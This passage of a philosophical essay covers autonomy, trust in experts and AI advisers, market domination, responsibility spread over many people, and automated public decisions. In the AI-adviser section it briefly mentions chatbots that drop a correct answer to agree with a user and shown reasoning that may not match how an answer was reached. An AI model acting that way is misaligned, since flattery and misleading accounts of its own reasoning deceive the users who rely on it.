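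Even quick feedback may be hard to interpret. Unemployment can rise because the cabinet blundered or because foreign customers stopped buying, and most people can't tell which from their own experience. Voters may then dismiss a competent government or keep an incompetent one that was lucky. They need some idea of who was responsible for the result, though not a theory of the whole economy.

### Measuring influence in bits

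Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a way to measure how much influence an agent has, whatever it wants. They think of its actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own senses, and calculate how much information could get through. In symbols:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and S is the state the agent later perceives. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information S provides about A. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions.

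For example, a drinks machine might have four buttons, each of which reliably gives a different drink. If someone presses the buttons equally often, each drink has a probability of 1/4, and anyone who sees the drink learns which button she pressed, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. No other way of choosing buttons gives more, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons give tea, nobody can tell from the drink which button she pressed, and her empowerment is zero. If two give tea and two give coffee, her empowerment is 1 bit, because two buttons with the same effect count as one option.

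If every button gives a drink at random, her empowerment is also zero, even though the drinks vary. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects this with learned helplessness, the psychologist Martin Seligman's term for the harm people may suffer when they cannot escape situations in which their actions seem to have random results or none.

Measuring empowerment helps expose false choices. A saver choosing between two identical pension funds has no empowerment over her pension. The measure also distinguishes individual from collective influence. A single voter has almost no empowerment over the result of an election because her chance of deciding it is minute, while an electorate that could act as one in choosing between two candidates would have 1 bit.

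But a person can have a high score without knowing what her actions do. The measure is a maximum over all ways of acting, so someone who has no idea which button gives tea still has 2 bits, the same as someone who knows the machine well. Klyubin and colleagues also count only influence that the agent can perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, this adds nothing to her empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it. The nurse's small part in closing a distant factory also adds nothing to her empowerment if she never hears of it.

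People can also have a great deal of influence over things they do not care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an AI assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment could make the mistake of favouring this kind of influence. It might prefer a drinks machine with one drink and 1,024 display colours, which offers 10 bits of influence, to the machine with four drinks, which offers 2. Influence can also fail to get people anything they want. If the machine is miswired so that every button gives the wrong drink, a customer who trusts the labels still has 2 bits of influence but never gets the drink they chose.

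Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a goal-based measure that Heitzig had developed with Potham. This measure combines how likely a person would be to get each thing she might want if she tried. The researchers prove that someone who can reliably get any of many different things must have a good deal of empowerment, but that a good deal of empowerment does not guarantee this ability. In simulations of random environments, the measures they compared were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

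### Is access enough?

Winner imagined an objector who would be happy with a drinks machine that works. The objector argues that people can use a waste-disposal unit without understanding electricity, and catch a plane without understanding how the airline is organised. The objector finds this liberating because it leaves people time for work, travel and leisure, and concludes that "Access is really all that is required." This is roughly Whitehead's remark applied to household appliances.

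Winner replied that people who live this way are less active than they look. They do more and more, at greater speed and over longer distances, but are "almost totally docile" about the design, operation and output of the systems they use. They choose only among the buttons they are given. Winner thought the objector's view would make being a citizen the same as being a consumer.

Consumers have somewhat more power than this suggests. A firm whose telephones do not sell will usually design different ones, so customers influence design through the same sort of feedback that works on shops and governments. But poor sales show only that people dislike a telephone, not why, and nobody can buy a feature that no firm offers. Where there is only one supplier, customers lose most of this influence. Consumer choice is therefore a better answer to Winner's complaint about outputs than to his complaint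 about design.

Regulation is a bigger difficulty for Winner. He thought the consumer movement of his day confirmed his view, because its members wanted safe, well-made goods so that they could stop caring how the goods were made. That may be a fair account of their motives, but a rule can change a design whatever its supporters' motives. American federal rules have required seat belts in new cars since 1968, nine years before Winner's book came out, and changed the cars of millions of drivers who had never looked under the bonnet. Winner could answer that officials and engineers wrote the standards, but campaigners and politicians had pressed for them. Getting others to act on one's behalf is also a form of agency, so "docile" is too strong a word for people who can get a design banned.

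Still, access to the product would not have been enough to get those rules written. Drivers can tell that a seat is uncomfortable, but hardly any can tell that a fuel tank will burst in a collision until it does. Somebody has to examine the tank beforehand, and drivers need a good reason to believe that person because they cannot check the work themselves.

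## Can relying on experts still be thinking for oneself?

A driver who takes an engineer's word that a fuel tank will not burst has not tested it herself. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that such a belief can still be rational, and that insisting on making up her own mind would often be less so. It is harder to say whether she is still thinking for herself.

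### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig's argument rests on the principle that if the engineer has good reasons to believe the tank is safe, and the driver has good reasons to believe that the engineer has them, then the driver has good reasons to believe it too. This holds even if she could never learn to run the tests and would not understand the results. Hardwig himself believed in relativity, although he had been unable to master first-year calculus. Without this principle, he argued, a great many beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

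Hardwig denied that the driver's reasons are evidence about the tank, because the engineer's tests support the conclusion equally well whether or not the driver has heard of them. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this claim. The disagreement matters less than it seems, since her belief depends on the engineer's work on either view.

Immanuel Kant made "think for oneself" a basic rule for avoiding error. Hardwig called this a romantic ideal, and thought anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient can ask other doctors about her own doctor, but then she is relying on more doctors. She can object to the diagnosis, but only people with medical training can tell whether her objection is sound. She may have to accept that it isn't, even though it still seems sound to her.

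Hardwig allowed some exceptions. The patient can refuse to defer if she has reason to think the doctor is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another doctor, who can ignore the motives and check the argument. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement or admit that her choice between them is not rational.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the group knows the result.

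### Arguments that cross several fields

Those 99 authors at least all worked in particle physics. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argued that practical decisions now depend on chains of reasoning through several fields whose members cannot understand one another. Lumsden and Ulatowski explain in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment* that his title plays on the Enlightenment's hope that people would think for themselves instead of deferring to religious authority. Extreme specialisation makes people defer to specialists instead.

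One of Millgram's examples is the choice of shielding for a nuclear reactor. The premises belong to particle physics, the inferences to chemistry, and the conclusion to nuclear engineering. Each specialist can assess only one part, so nobody can assess the whole argument.

Millgram argues that the engineer cannot even pick good physicists and chemists, because she would have to know their subjects to tell the good ones from the bad. He points to university deans, who cannot judge job candidates outside their own field and have to rely on the department's recommendation. The department itself often goes by the number of a candidate's publications, which leaves the judgement to the people who reviewed them.

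Even if she picks her specialists well, they will reason by standards she does not share. Millgram calls such people "logical aliens". A philosopher may find an argument elegant that a historian finds roundabout and fragile, and may see only piles of evidence in a case the historian finds decisive. Millgram suggests, without quite committing himself, that people keep their autonomy when they delegate only to someone who reasons as they would. If he is right, relying on these specialists threatens her autonomy.

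The last step concerns mistakes that arise when one field uses another's results. Every argument has what philosophers call defeaters, facts that would show it does not work. For example, a chemist's result might hold only below a certain temperature. Any chemist would know to check the temperature, but an engineer who borrows the result might not. The shielding could then fail even if all three specialists did their own jobs perfectly.

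Millgram cites the mortgage crash as a sign that outsiders could not check high finance. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he describes a society in which "everyone is everybody else's client" and people manage by improvising. He also thinks specialisation has become so extreme that "this difference in degree has come to amount to a difference in kind". If he is right, people had lost much of their intellectual independence before AI.

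Things may not be quite so bad, because fields share some tools. Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, points out that game theory and Bayesian statistics are used in many disciplines and help their members understand one another. But these shared tools help specialists much more than they help the nurse, who has not studied game theory.

### Three kinds of intellectual autonomy

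The most detailed reply is *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. He accepts that specialists in different fields cannot understand one another but denies that this makes autonomy impossible. He thinks "intellectual autonomy" covers several things that people could have together when there was less to know.

Direct autonomy is understanding for oneself the reasons for one's beliefs. Delegational autonomy is choosing, for one's own reasons, to trust people whose work one cannot follow, while remaining responsible for the whole. Management autonomy is deciding for oneself how large bodies of knowledge fit together, without learning the details of each. A minister who has to combine advice from epidemiologists, economists and lawyers needs a lot of management autonomy, and would probably have less of it if she spent the year learning epidemiology.

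Delegational autonomy requires some way of telling whom to trust. Nguyen replies to Millgram that although outsiders can't judge experts' arguments, they can sometimes judge their results. He calls a result that a layperson can recognise a litmus test. Anyone can test a self-described expert axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing to a target. Hardly anyone can test an aeronautical engineer this way, but planes seldom crash, so people have reason to trust the field as a whole. They can then trust its licences and rankings, and through them the individual engineer.

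Theoretical physics has no such test of its own. For fields like this, Nguyen borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of indirect calibration. Laypeople can see whether reactors work, which gives them a reason to trust nuclear engineers. Nuclear engineers rely on physics, so laypeople have a reason to trust physicists too. The same reasoning can support distrust. Nguyen imagines a field called Jungian macroeconomics, with its own departments and journal. Outsiders can't fault its arguments, but if every field that uses its results starts to fail, they can stop believing it.

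These methods give people only distant control over what they believe. But Nguyen contrasts them with servility, in which a person accepts any claim to authority without question. Someone who stops trusting nutritionists because they keep reversing their advice has made her own judgement, even though she could not run a nutrition study.

Nguyen also argues that people can keep their autonomy when they delegate to someone who reasons differently from them. He is bad at accounting, so he trusts his accountant precisely because the accountant does not think like him. He does see the appeal of relying on someone who reasons exactly as he does. More than ten years ago he decided that something was deeply wrong with Hegel's philosophy, and although he has forgotten why, relying on his former self does not seem to make him less autonomous. But someone who reasoned exactly as he does would also be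 bad at accounting. People who want to get things right often need someone unlike themselves, and they have to trust that person's way of reasoning as well as the conclusion.

Nguyen thinks the most serious problem Millgram raises is the mistakes made when work passes from one specialist to another, and that explaining more can make it worse. Suppose a researcher invents a better blood test for dopamine. She could explain the method to every scientist who wants it and let them run the test themselves. They would have all her data, but also many chances to make mistakes that only she would notice. Or she could set up a laboratory that takes samples collected in a specified way and sends back only the dopamine level. People could still make mistakes when collecting the sample or using the result, but she could guard against many of these with careful instructions and warnings.

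This is why Nguyen's kinds of autonomy conflict. The open method gives other scientists more direct autonomy, but it tempts them to rely on their own shaky grasp of her work. The laboratory helps them delegate well and think about how the test fits into their research. Its drawback is that a zoologist who wants to adapt the test for gorillas may need months or years of training. Nguyen would let the researcher publish her method openly, as long as people who are not experts in blood testing order the test when they need a result.

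The nurse could face the same problem if her pension fund sent her every trade it made. She would have more information, but she might misread a number and leave a good fund. An annual figure for charges that she could compare across funds would probably help her more.

### Where choosing whom to trust is not enough

Millgram answered in *Are you Serious?* (2018) that successes and failures are both hard to trace to the field responsible for them. A working reactor draws on many specialisms, and outsiders do not know which parts of physics its engineers used, so it would be odd to conclude from the reactor that string theory is doing well.

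He proposed looking at all the fields that use a discipline's results. If several of them get into trouble, investigators should start with the field they all depend on. He calls the desired condition "refractive equilibrium", in which no field's members think they would do better by relying on different fields. This could help a research council, but a layperson cannot survey the whole network. People in different fields can also be satisfied with one another's work and still be wrong, as astrologers and the publishers of their almanacs might be.

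In *Resisting the great endarkenment* (2018), the philosopher Heather Douglas objected that Millgram's picture of specialists who cannot talk to outsiders is too stark. She agreed that people can judge a chess master, a mechanic or a dentist by results, but this is harder with a climate scientist or an epidemiologist, because the results may take decades and have many possible causes. Douglas thinks these experts should have to explain their judgements to non-experts, including why they reject other views. They need not lay out all their evidence, but someone who can't give any such explanation should not count as an expert.

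Millgram doubted that this works everywhere. He once took a painter to lunch because he admired the philosophical intelligence of the man's paintings, but found him remarkably inarticulate about them. He decided that his questions were at fault, since the man thought in images. More damagingly, Douglas herself admits that fake experts can talk well. She suggests that real ones have integrity, which shows in how they respond to criticism and new evidence. That seems right, but laypeople will often struggle to tell a good response from a clever evasion.

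Some fields may have neither a litmus test nor a link to a field that has one. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls them cognitive islands, and his likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics. High finance may be a cognitive swamp, his term for a field that is nearly as isolated for a time. On an island, people have to choose an adviser using the same judgement that may need correcting. Someone with a fairly reliable moral sense may choose well, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse. Nguyen stresses that this can also happen to careful, well-meaning people.

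This limits how far delegational autonomy can meet the four tests of meaningful agency. The nurse can let an engineer decide whether her car is safe, because a bad engineer's mistakes will eventually show up in accident figures. Whether she should give up her job to look after her mother is partly a moral question, and if she takes advice from the wrong person, the mistake won't show up in any such figures. Delegation is therefore safer when experts choose the means to her ends than when they choose the ends.

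She does have some evidence about ends. In his interview, Millgram argues that adults learn what matters to them by being disappointed and pleasantly surprised. If she gives up nursing and is miserable, she has learned something no expert could have told her with confidence, but she may not be able to get her job back.

### An AI adviser

Suppose the nurse takes her questions to a chatbot. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that AI can count as an authority in a functional sense, because the knowledge gap between a user and the machine resembles the one between a layperson and an expert. If he is right, she can ask of the chatbot what Nguyen and Douglas would have her ask of a human expert.

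A person can easily test some of a chatbot's answers but not others. If it explains how to restart her boiler, she will know within minutes whether it was right. If it recommends a pension fund, she may not know for decades, and if it gives her moral advice about her mother, she may never know. She would once have gone to a plumber, a financial adviser and a priest for these answers, and she would not have trusted the priest because the plumber fixed the boiler. But she may trust a chatbot's moral advice because its boiler instructions worked. Indirect calibration does not justify this, because success in plumbing would support the moral advice only if plumbing relied on moral philosophy.

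AI and other software can also create new litmus tests. Nguyen wrote that he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Proof-checking programs can now verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so a layperson can see whether the proof passes. She still has to trust someone else's judgment that the formal statement means what the mathematicians say it means.

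The chatbot's record is harder to inspect than that of aeronautical engineering. Plane crashes make the news, but a chatbot's mistakes mostly happen in private conversations, and many users never discover them. Developers and outside testers publish scores, but their test questions may not resemble hers, and the company may replace the model before she learns how its advice turned out. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that a system deserves deference only if it has shown sustained accuracy in its field, people can keep checking its reliability, and users can tell when something has gone wrong. Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close.

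She could also compare sources, but only independent ones help much. Suppose two advisers are each wrong about one question in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one question in a hundred, but if they make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on one in ten and she learns nothing from their agreement. Two chatbots trained on much the same text fall somewhere in between, and she has no easy way to find out where. Doctors also read the same textbooks, so this is partly an old problem.

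If Nguyen is right about his accountant, the chatbot does not have to reason as she would either. The danger is that it may seem to. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links the reasoning chatbots display to users' tendency to see them as humanlike and as superior thinkers, and therefore as fit to defer to. People do not usually treat a calculator or a clock as an authority in this way. But the steps a chatbot displays may not be how it reached its answer.

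Chatbots weaken Douglas's test. Few people can explain climate science fluently without having studied it, so a person's good explanation is some evidence of expertise. But a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Douglas's suggestion about integrity is more useful here, because the nurse can test the chatbot by raising an objection she knows is silly. If it abandons a correct answer to agree with her, she has reason to trust its other answers less.

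Lange mainly asks how much weight users should give an AI that does deserve to count as an authority. For AI, Lange rejects the view that users should replace their own reasons with the system's answer, a view close to Hardwig's on experts. The argument for it is that adding a weaker judgement to a better one only makes the result less accurate. Lange disagrees partly because an opaque system with an impressive record can seem infallible, and users may wrongly assume that its answer already reflects everything they know.

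He thinks they should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, the system has shown bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account. For example, the system may have no record that a patient stopped taking a drug last week.

Lange presents this as weighing all the evidence, but under his rule the user defers whenever none of the four situations arises. She can judge for herself whether she left out the drug, but she needs published test results and independent advisers to recognise the other situations. Someone who has neither may follow Lange's rule conscientiously and still defer to a bad system.

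AI might nevertheless help with the mistakes that worry Millgram most. He suggested training people in two fields so that they could catch errors between the fields, and Lumsden and Ulatowski give even more importance to people who specialise in several. Few people can master particle physics, chemistry and nuclear engineering. A system competent in all three could follow the whole shielding argument and point out that the chemist's result does not hold at the reactor's temperature. Schliesser is less hopeful, and expects advanced AI systems to have as much trouble coordinating with one another as human specialists do.

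Even if he is wrong, the three specialists would have to decide whether to believe the system, and none of them could check its whole argument. Each could check the part in their own field, which is more than a layperson could do. For the parts that connect the fields, they would have to rely on the system's record with earlier reactors, much as passengers rely on the record of planes.

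## Is a person free, or responsible, when no one chose the outcome?

Some misfortunes, unlike a doctor's bad advice, come from events that nobody decided on. Suppose a tin mine in Indonesia runs out, the price of tin rises, and a sardine cannery in Portugal closes a production line and lays off a machinist. The traders who bid up the price had never heard of her, and her manager would have liked to keep her. Philosophers disagree about whether losing her job this way makes her less free, and it is unclear whether anyone is responsible.

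### Whether a market can make someone unfree

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek defined freedom as the absence of coercion. In this sense, one person coerces another by controlling her circumstances so that she has to serve his ends instead of her own. Hayek noted that in English, circumstances can "compel" a person, but only other people can "coerce" her. Nobody closed the line in order to make the machinist do anything, so Hayek would say that losing her job affects her freedom no more than a fire or a flood would.

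Hayek accepted uncomfortable consequences of this view. In his account, a man who takes a miserable job because his family would otherwise starve is not coerced, even if only one employer will have him, and a penniless vagabond is freer than a well-fed conscript. Hayek held that freedom does not depend on how many options a person has, which puts him at odds with Raz. He thought that people who confused liberty with the power to get what one wants had helped governments destroy liberty in its own name.

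Hayek allowed some exceptions. If all but one of the springs in an oasis dry up, the owner of the last one can make the settlers do whatever he likes. A manager in a mining town can tyrannise a man he dislikes, and when jobs are very scarce, an employer can threaten dismissal to make a worker do things he never agreed to. Hayek thought such cases would be rare in a prosperous, competitive society.

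These exceptions fit Hayek's definition poorly. The owner of the spring did not dry up the others, any more than the last employer caused the shortage of jobs. Hayek could answer that the employer only offers bad terms, while the owner can demand anything. But the owner can do so only because the settlers need water and have nowhere else to get it, so a person's options seem to matter after all. Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, an extract from a book by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, also treats the definition as the great flaw in Hayek's system. Rothbard would limit coercion to physical violence and the threat of it. This is tidier, but it means that the mining-town manager coerces nobody if he ruins people without using or threatening violence.

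The philosopher Otteson, in *Democracy and People over Profit*, defends layoffs by arguing that everyone has an equal right to choose. Customers who will not pay more for sardines have decided to spend their money on something else, and the machinist has no more right to overrule them than they have to overrule her. Making the cannery keep her at a loss would rank her aims above theirs. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the layoff wrongs her, but it does not show that she is as free as before, because people can be entitled to do things that leave others with fewer choices.

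Pettit thinks of freedom as non-domination. Kandiyali explains in *Should Socialists be Republicans?* that, on this view, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's affairs, whether or not it ever does. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

On this view, the machinist's freedom depended on her position before the price of tin changed. If her manager could sack her on a whim, she was unfree even in the years when he didn't, and she probably tried to please him. If he needed a good reason and she could challenge him before a tribunal, he did not dominate her in this respect, and the layoff does not change that. The price of tin cannot dominate her, because Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, can dominate someone.

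William Clare Roberts, a political theorist who has written a book on Marx's *Capital*, thinks that markets do dominate people. He told Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination* that everyone's livelihood in a market depends on many other people's decisions, which nobody can predict or control. Roberts calls this impersonal domination. It affects capitalists too, because an owner who kept the line open out of loyalty might lose the whole cannery to a competitor. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* distinguishes the market's power over everyone from the power of capitalists as a class over workers, under which the machinist can leave any particular employer but has to find another.

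Kandiyali is sympathetic to socialism but doubts that the market dominates anyone in Pettit's sense. Buyers and sellers scattered across the world have no common will to impose on the machinist. Competition also restrains employers, since a manager who sacks good workers out of spite will tend to lose money. *Slavery with extra steps* tries to defend the claim that the market dominates people by extending Pettit's idea of discursive control, roughly a person's standing as someone others have to reason with. The machinist lacks this standing in the tin market, but so do the traders.

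Kandiyali says instead that people in a market lack self-determination. He imagines a society that makes its economic decisions by lottery, where nobody dominates anybody but the members still do not run their own economic lives. Lack of self-determination seems to describe the machinist's trouble better than domination does. But she could decide the price of tin by herself only by ruling over everyone who buys it, so any self-determination here has to be collective. Roberts admits that nobody yet knows how to organise production cooperatively across the world, and he calls the results of command economies catastrophic.

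People can have more modest collective control without planning the tin trade. A parliament cannot replace the tin in an exhausted mine, but it can decide how much notice the machinist gets, how long she can draw benefits and whether the state pays for her retraining. Nobody chose the price change, but voters and politicians did choose much of its effect on her. This also weakens Hayek's comparison with floods, since people whose town floods every spring may reasonably blame a council that refused to build a wall.

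### Rule by nobody

Suppose the machinist then applies for unemployment benefit and the office refuses, because its records wrongly show that she resigned. The clerk can see the record but not change it. The mistake came from a payroll contractor, which deals only with the cannery.

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political philosopher Arendt (1969) described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which no one can be held responsible. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one left to ask. She thought it made violence more attractive, since people with a grievance had nobody to argue with.

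Hayek admired a very similar arrangement. He thought people were free under general laws because the lawgiver does not know whom the rules will affect and the judge has no choice about how to apply them. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on anyone's arbitrary will, whereas a clerk who could change records as she pleased might do it for her friends.

Part of this disagreement disappears in the machinist's case. She knew that people who resign get no benefit, so she did not resign. Her trouble comes from somebody applying Hayek's general rule to a false record, not from the rule itself, and she cannot find anyone with the power to correct the record. Impersonal rules protect people from favouritism only if some person can hear complaints that the rules have been misapplied. Arendt's description fits offices without such a person. It is too gloomy about offices with a working appeal, although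 an appeal that takes a year may not help someone who owes rent on Friday.

### Many hands and many excuses

It is hard to say who is to blame for the refusal. The contractor typed the wrong code, a programmer let that code stop a claim automatically, a senior official cut the staff who used to check, and the clerk sent the letter. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

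One common solution is to blame whoever is at the top, and another is to blame the whole organisation. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. The minister may never have heard of the code, and blaming the whole department treats an official who warned about the code like the one who ignored her. Thompson would judge each person separately, by whether she helped to cause the result and whether she acted willingly. Officials who make excuses tend to deny one or the other. An official may plead that somebody else would have signed the order if she had refused, which may well be true, but she still signed it.

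The philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that people are too quick to conclude that no one is responsible in such cases. In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The machinist's case looks fragmented. The contractor is responsible for the wrong code and the senior official for the missing check, though if the machinist loses her flat, each can say that he did not evict anyone.

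When many people share responsibility, some of their shares can be very small. *Democratic Responsibility* discusses the 2008 financial crisis, for which *The Economist* blamed a long list of people, including hundreds of thousands of homeowners who had borrowed slightly too much. A single homeowner's share of the blame for a global recession is so small that it hardly seems worth mentioning to her. But the head of a bank that sold thousands of these loans had a much larger share, so the length of the list is not a reason to excuse everyone on it.

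Winner was more pessimistic. He pointed out that in ordinary ethics special circumstances can excuse a person, as when a driver hits a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a speeding car. He thought large organisations consist of "vast webs of extenuating circumstances", which excuse everyone inside them and leave only their victims unprotected. At his trial in 1961, Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, argued that he was only a small cog. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers said much the same about the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. Calley was supposedly too close to the killing to be at fault, since he was a mere instrument of the army, while his superiors were too far away to know about it or prevent it.

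The courts did not accept all of these excuses. An Israeli court sentenced Eichmann to death, and an American court martial convicted Calley of murder. His company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, was acquitted. Distance from the killing was therefore a better excuse than closeness to it, which is worrying if people with more power are usually further away. Winner also repeats a retired general's observation from war games that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much more willing to call in enormous firepower.

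People can also distance themselves from an outcome on purpose. Winner describes "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange beforehand not to receive information so they can later truthfully say they did not know. On Thompson's approach this should not excuse them, because they chose to be ignorant. But the arrangement can make their part very hard to prove. Winner mentions a presidential panel of the late 1960s that often could not find out where in the Pentagon important decisions were made.

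### Accountability sinks and how to drain them

Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, describes a related arrangement, the accountability sink, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It is a procedure that makes a decision while keeping the complaints of those affected from reaching anyone who could change it. In one of his examples, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. A manager probably would not have chosen this if someone had described it to him first. A more ordinary example is the gate attendant who has to tell passengers that they cannot board. They shout at her, but she cannot change the policy, and their complaints do not reach the people who set it.

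The problem of many hands makes it difficult to find the right person afterwards, whereas an accountability sink stops information from reaching that person at all. The organisation then loses the feedback that lets people steer a system they do not understand. Davies thinks people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it, so shouting at the attendant is pointless as well as unkind. But whoever set up the procedure, or could add a way to appeal, is still responsible for leaving it as it is.

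Lawyers and politicians often decide in advance who will answer for a harm, so that no one has to search for a culprit. Germany's accident insurance law of 1884 made employers pay into funds that compensated injured workers without requiring them to prove that the employer was at fault. If a canning machine had crushed the machinist's finger, such a scheme could pay her without anyone finding out whether the guard, the training or the lighting was to blame. If premiums rise with the number of accidents, the employer also has a reason to make the machine safer.

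People can also be responsible because of the office they hold. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud. By resigning, the cabinet acknowledged that the government had to answer for what its officials had done. The punishment was mild, since Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and formed the next government. The parents still had to wait for compensation, many for years.

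Thompson later proposed a more forward-looking version in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. After a disaster, an independent investigation should identify both the individuals at fault and the defects in the organisation. Named overseers would then have to monitor and correct those defects. If the same thing happened again, the overseers could not claim that preventing it was nobody's job.

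These arrangements show that someone can be liable for an outcome nobody chose. They do not make anyone blameworthy, and an insurer's cheque may disappoint someone who wanted an admission that she was wronged. They also work badly when the person who must answer for the outcome cannot affect it. An overseer without a budget or the authority to stop anything is in much the same position as the gate attendant.

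### What automated decisions add

Suppose the benefits office has replaced its rules with a program that learned from past claims, and the program flags the machinist as a likely fraud. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had written that someone who sets up a program that evolves beyond his understanding does not have full responsibility, or full credit, for what it does. Minsky seems to have had successes in mind, but in 1977 Winner asked what would happen if such a program did something terrible. Its maker would then have an excuse too. That excuse is weak, because releasing something unpredictable is itself a choice. Many legal systems make the owners of dangerous animals pay for the harm they do, even though the owners can't predict exactly whom the animals will hurt.

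The legal philosopher John Danaher makes a different objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He thinks public decisions need both good results and an acceptable procedure, one that people can take part in and whose reasoning they can follow. Algorithms that find patterns in huge amounts of data may make better decisions than officials, so governments have a strong reason to use them. But if people cannot follow how these algorithms work, the decisions lose legitimacy even if they are better. Danaher models this on David Estlund's objection to rule by the wise, which is that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them.

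One response is to refuse to use such systems, which means giving up their benefits. Another is to keep them and add human reviewers, or help people understand more. Danaher doubts that either response will work without sacrificing other things people value.

His argument does not count against automation in general. A program that pays 65 per cent of a person's old wage is easier to understand than most officials' decisions. A loss of legitimacy also does not settle whether to use a system, since a patient waiting for a kidney might prefer the most accurate matching program to one she could understand. The argument is stronger when an authority uses force or withholds someone's income, because the person cannot refuse to deal with the authority and has to be able to argue back.

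*The Right to Explanation* (2022), by Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a more practical account of why people need explanations. She bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. People need to know the rules beforehand to plan, and the reasons afterwards to contest a mistake. The machinist cannot avoid looking like a fraud if nobody can tell her what looks fraudulent. This is also a problem for anyone who defends such a program on Hayek's grounds. The program is impersonal, as he wanted the law to be, but he also wanted people to know the rules.

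The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who use computer systems to exercise power owe an explanation to the whole political community, not only to an affected person such as the machinist. The community's reasonably competent members must be able to tell whether the power is legitimate and held by the right people. In the Dutch case, for example, the tax authority used a risk model in which not having Dutch nationality could raise a person's score. A parent who got a full explanation of her own case might have learned which form was incomplete, but someone had to examine the model and many cases together to learn that the system treated foreigners differently.

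Human officials are opaque too, and the people they make decisions about rarely demand to know how their brains work. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, some praised the knitting, but none mentioned the position. An official's account of why she refused a claim may be invented in the same way. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people.

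This is a good objection to demands for a complete account of a program's workings. It has less force against Vredenburgh and Lazar, who want reasons that people can use to check a decision. A claimant can challenge an official's false reason. If the official says that a machinist resigned, for example, the machinist can produce her layoff letter. Officials also vary, so a claimant who meets an unfair one may do better on appeal, while a single program can repeat its mistake in every office in the country. On the other hand, an investigator can run the same claim through a program a thousand times and change only the applicant's nationality, which nobody can do with a clerk. In this respect a program may be easier to check than a person, if its owner lets outsiders test it.

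European Union law gives the machinist some of what these philosophers ask for. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or the law authorises it. In cases of contract or consent, she can still insist on human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A benefits office would more likely rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

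The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules generously. In December 2023 it held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily, so a company cannot escape the rules just by having an employee send the letter. In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

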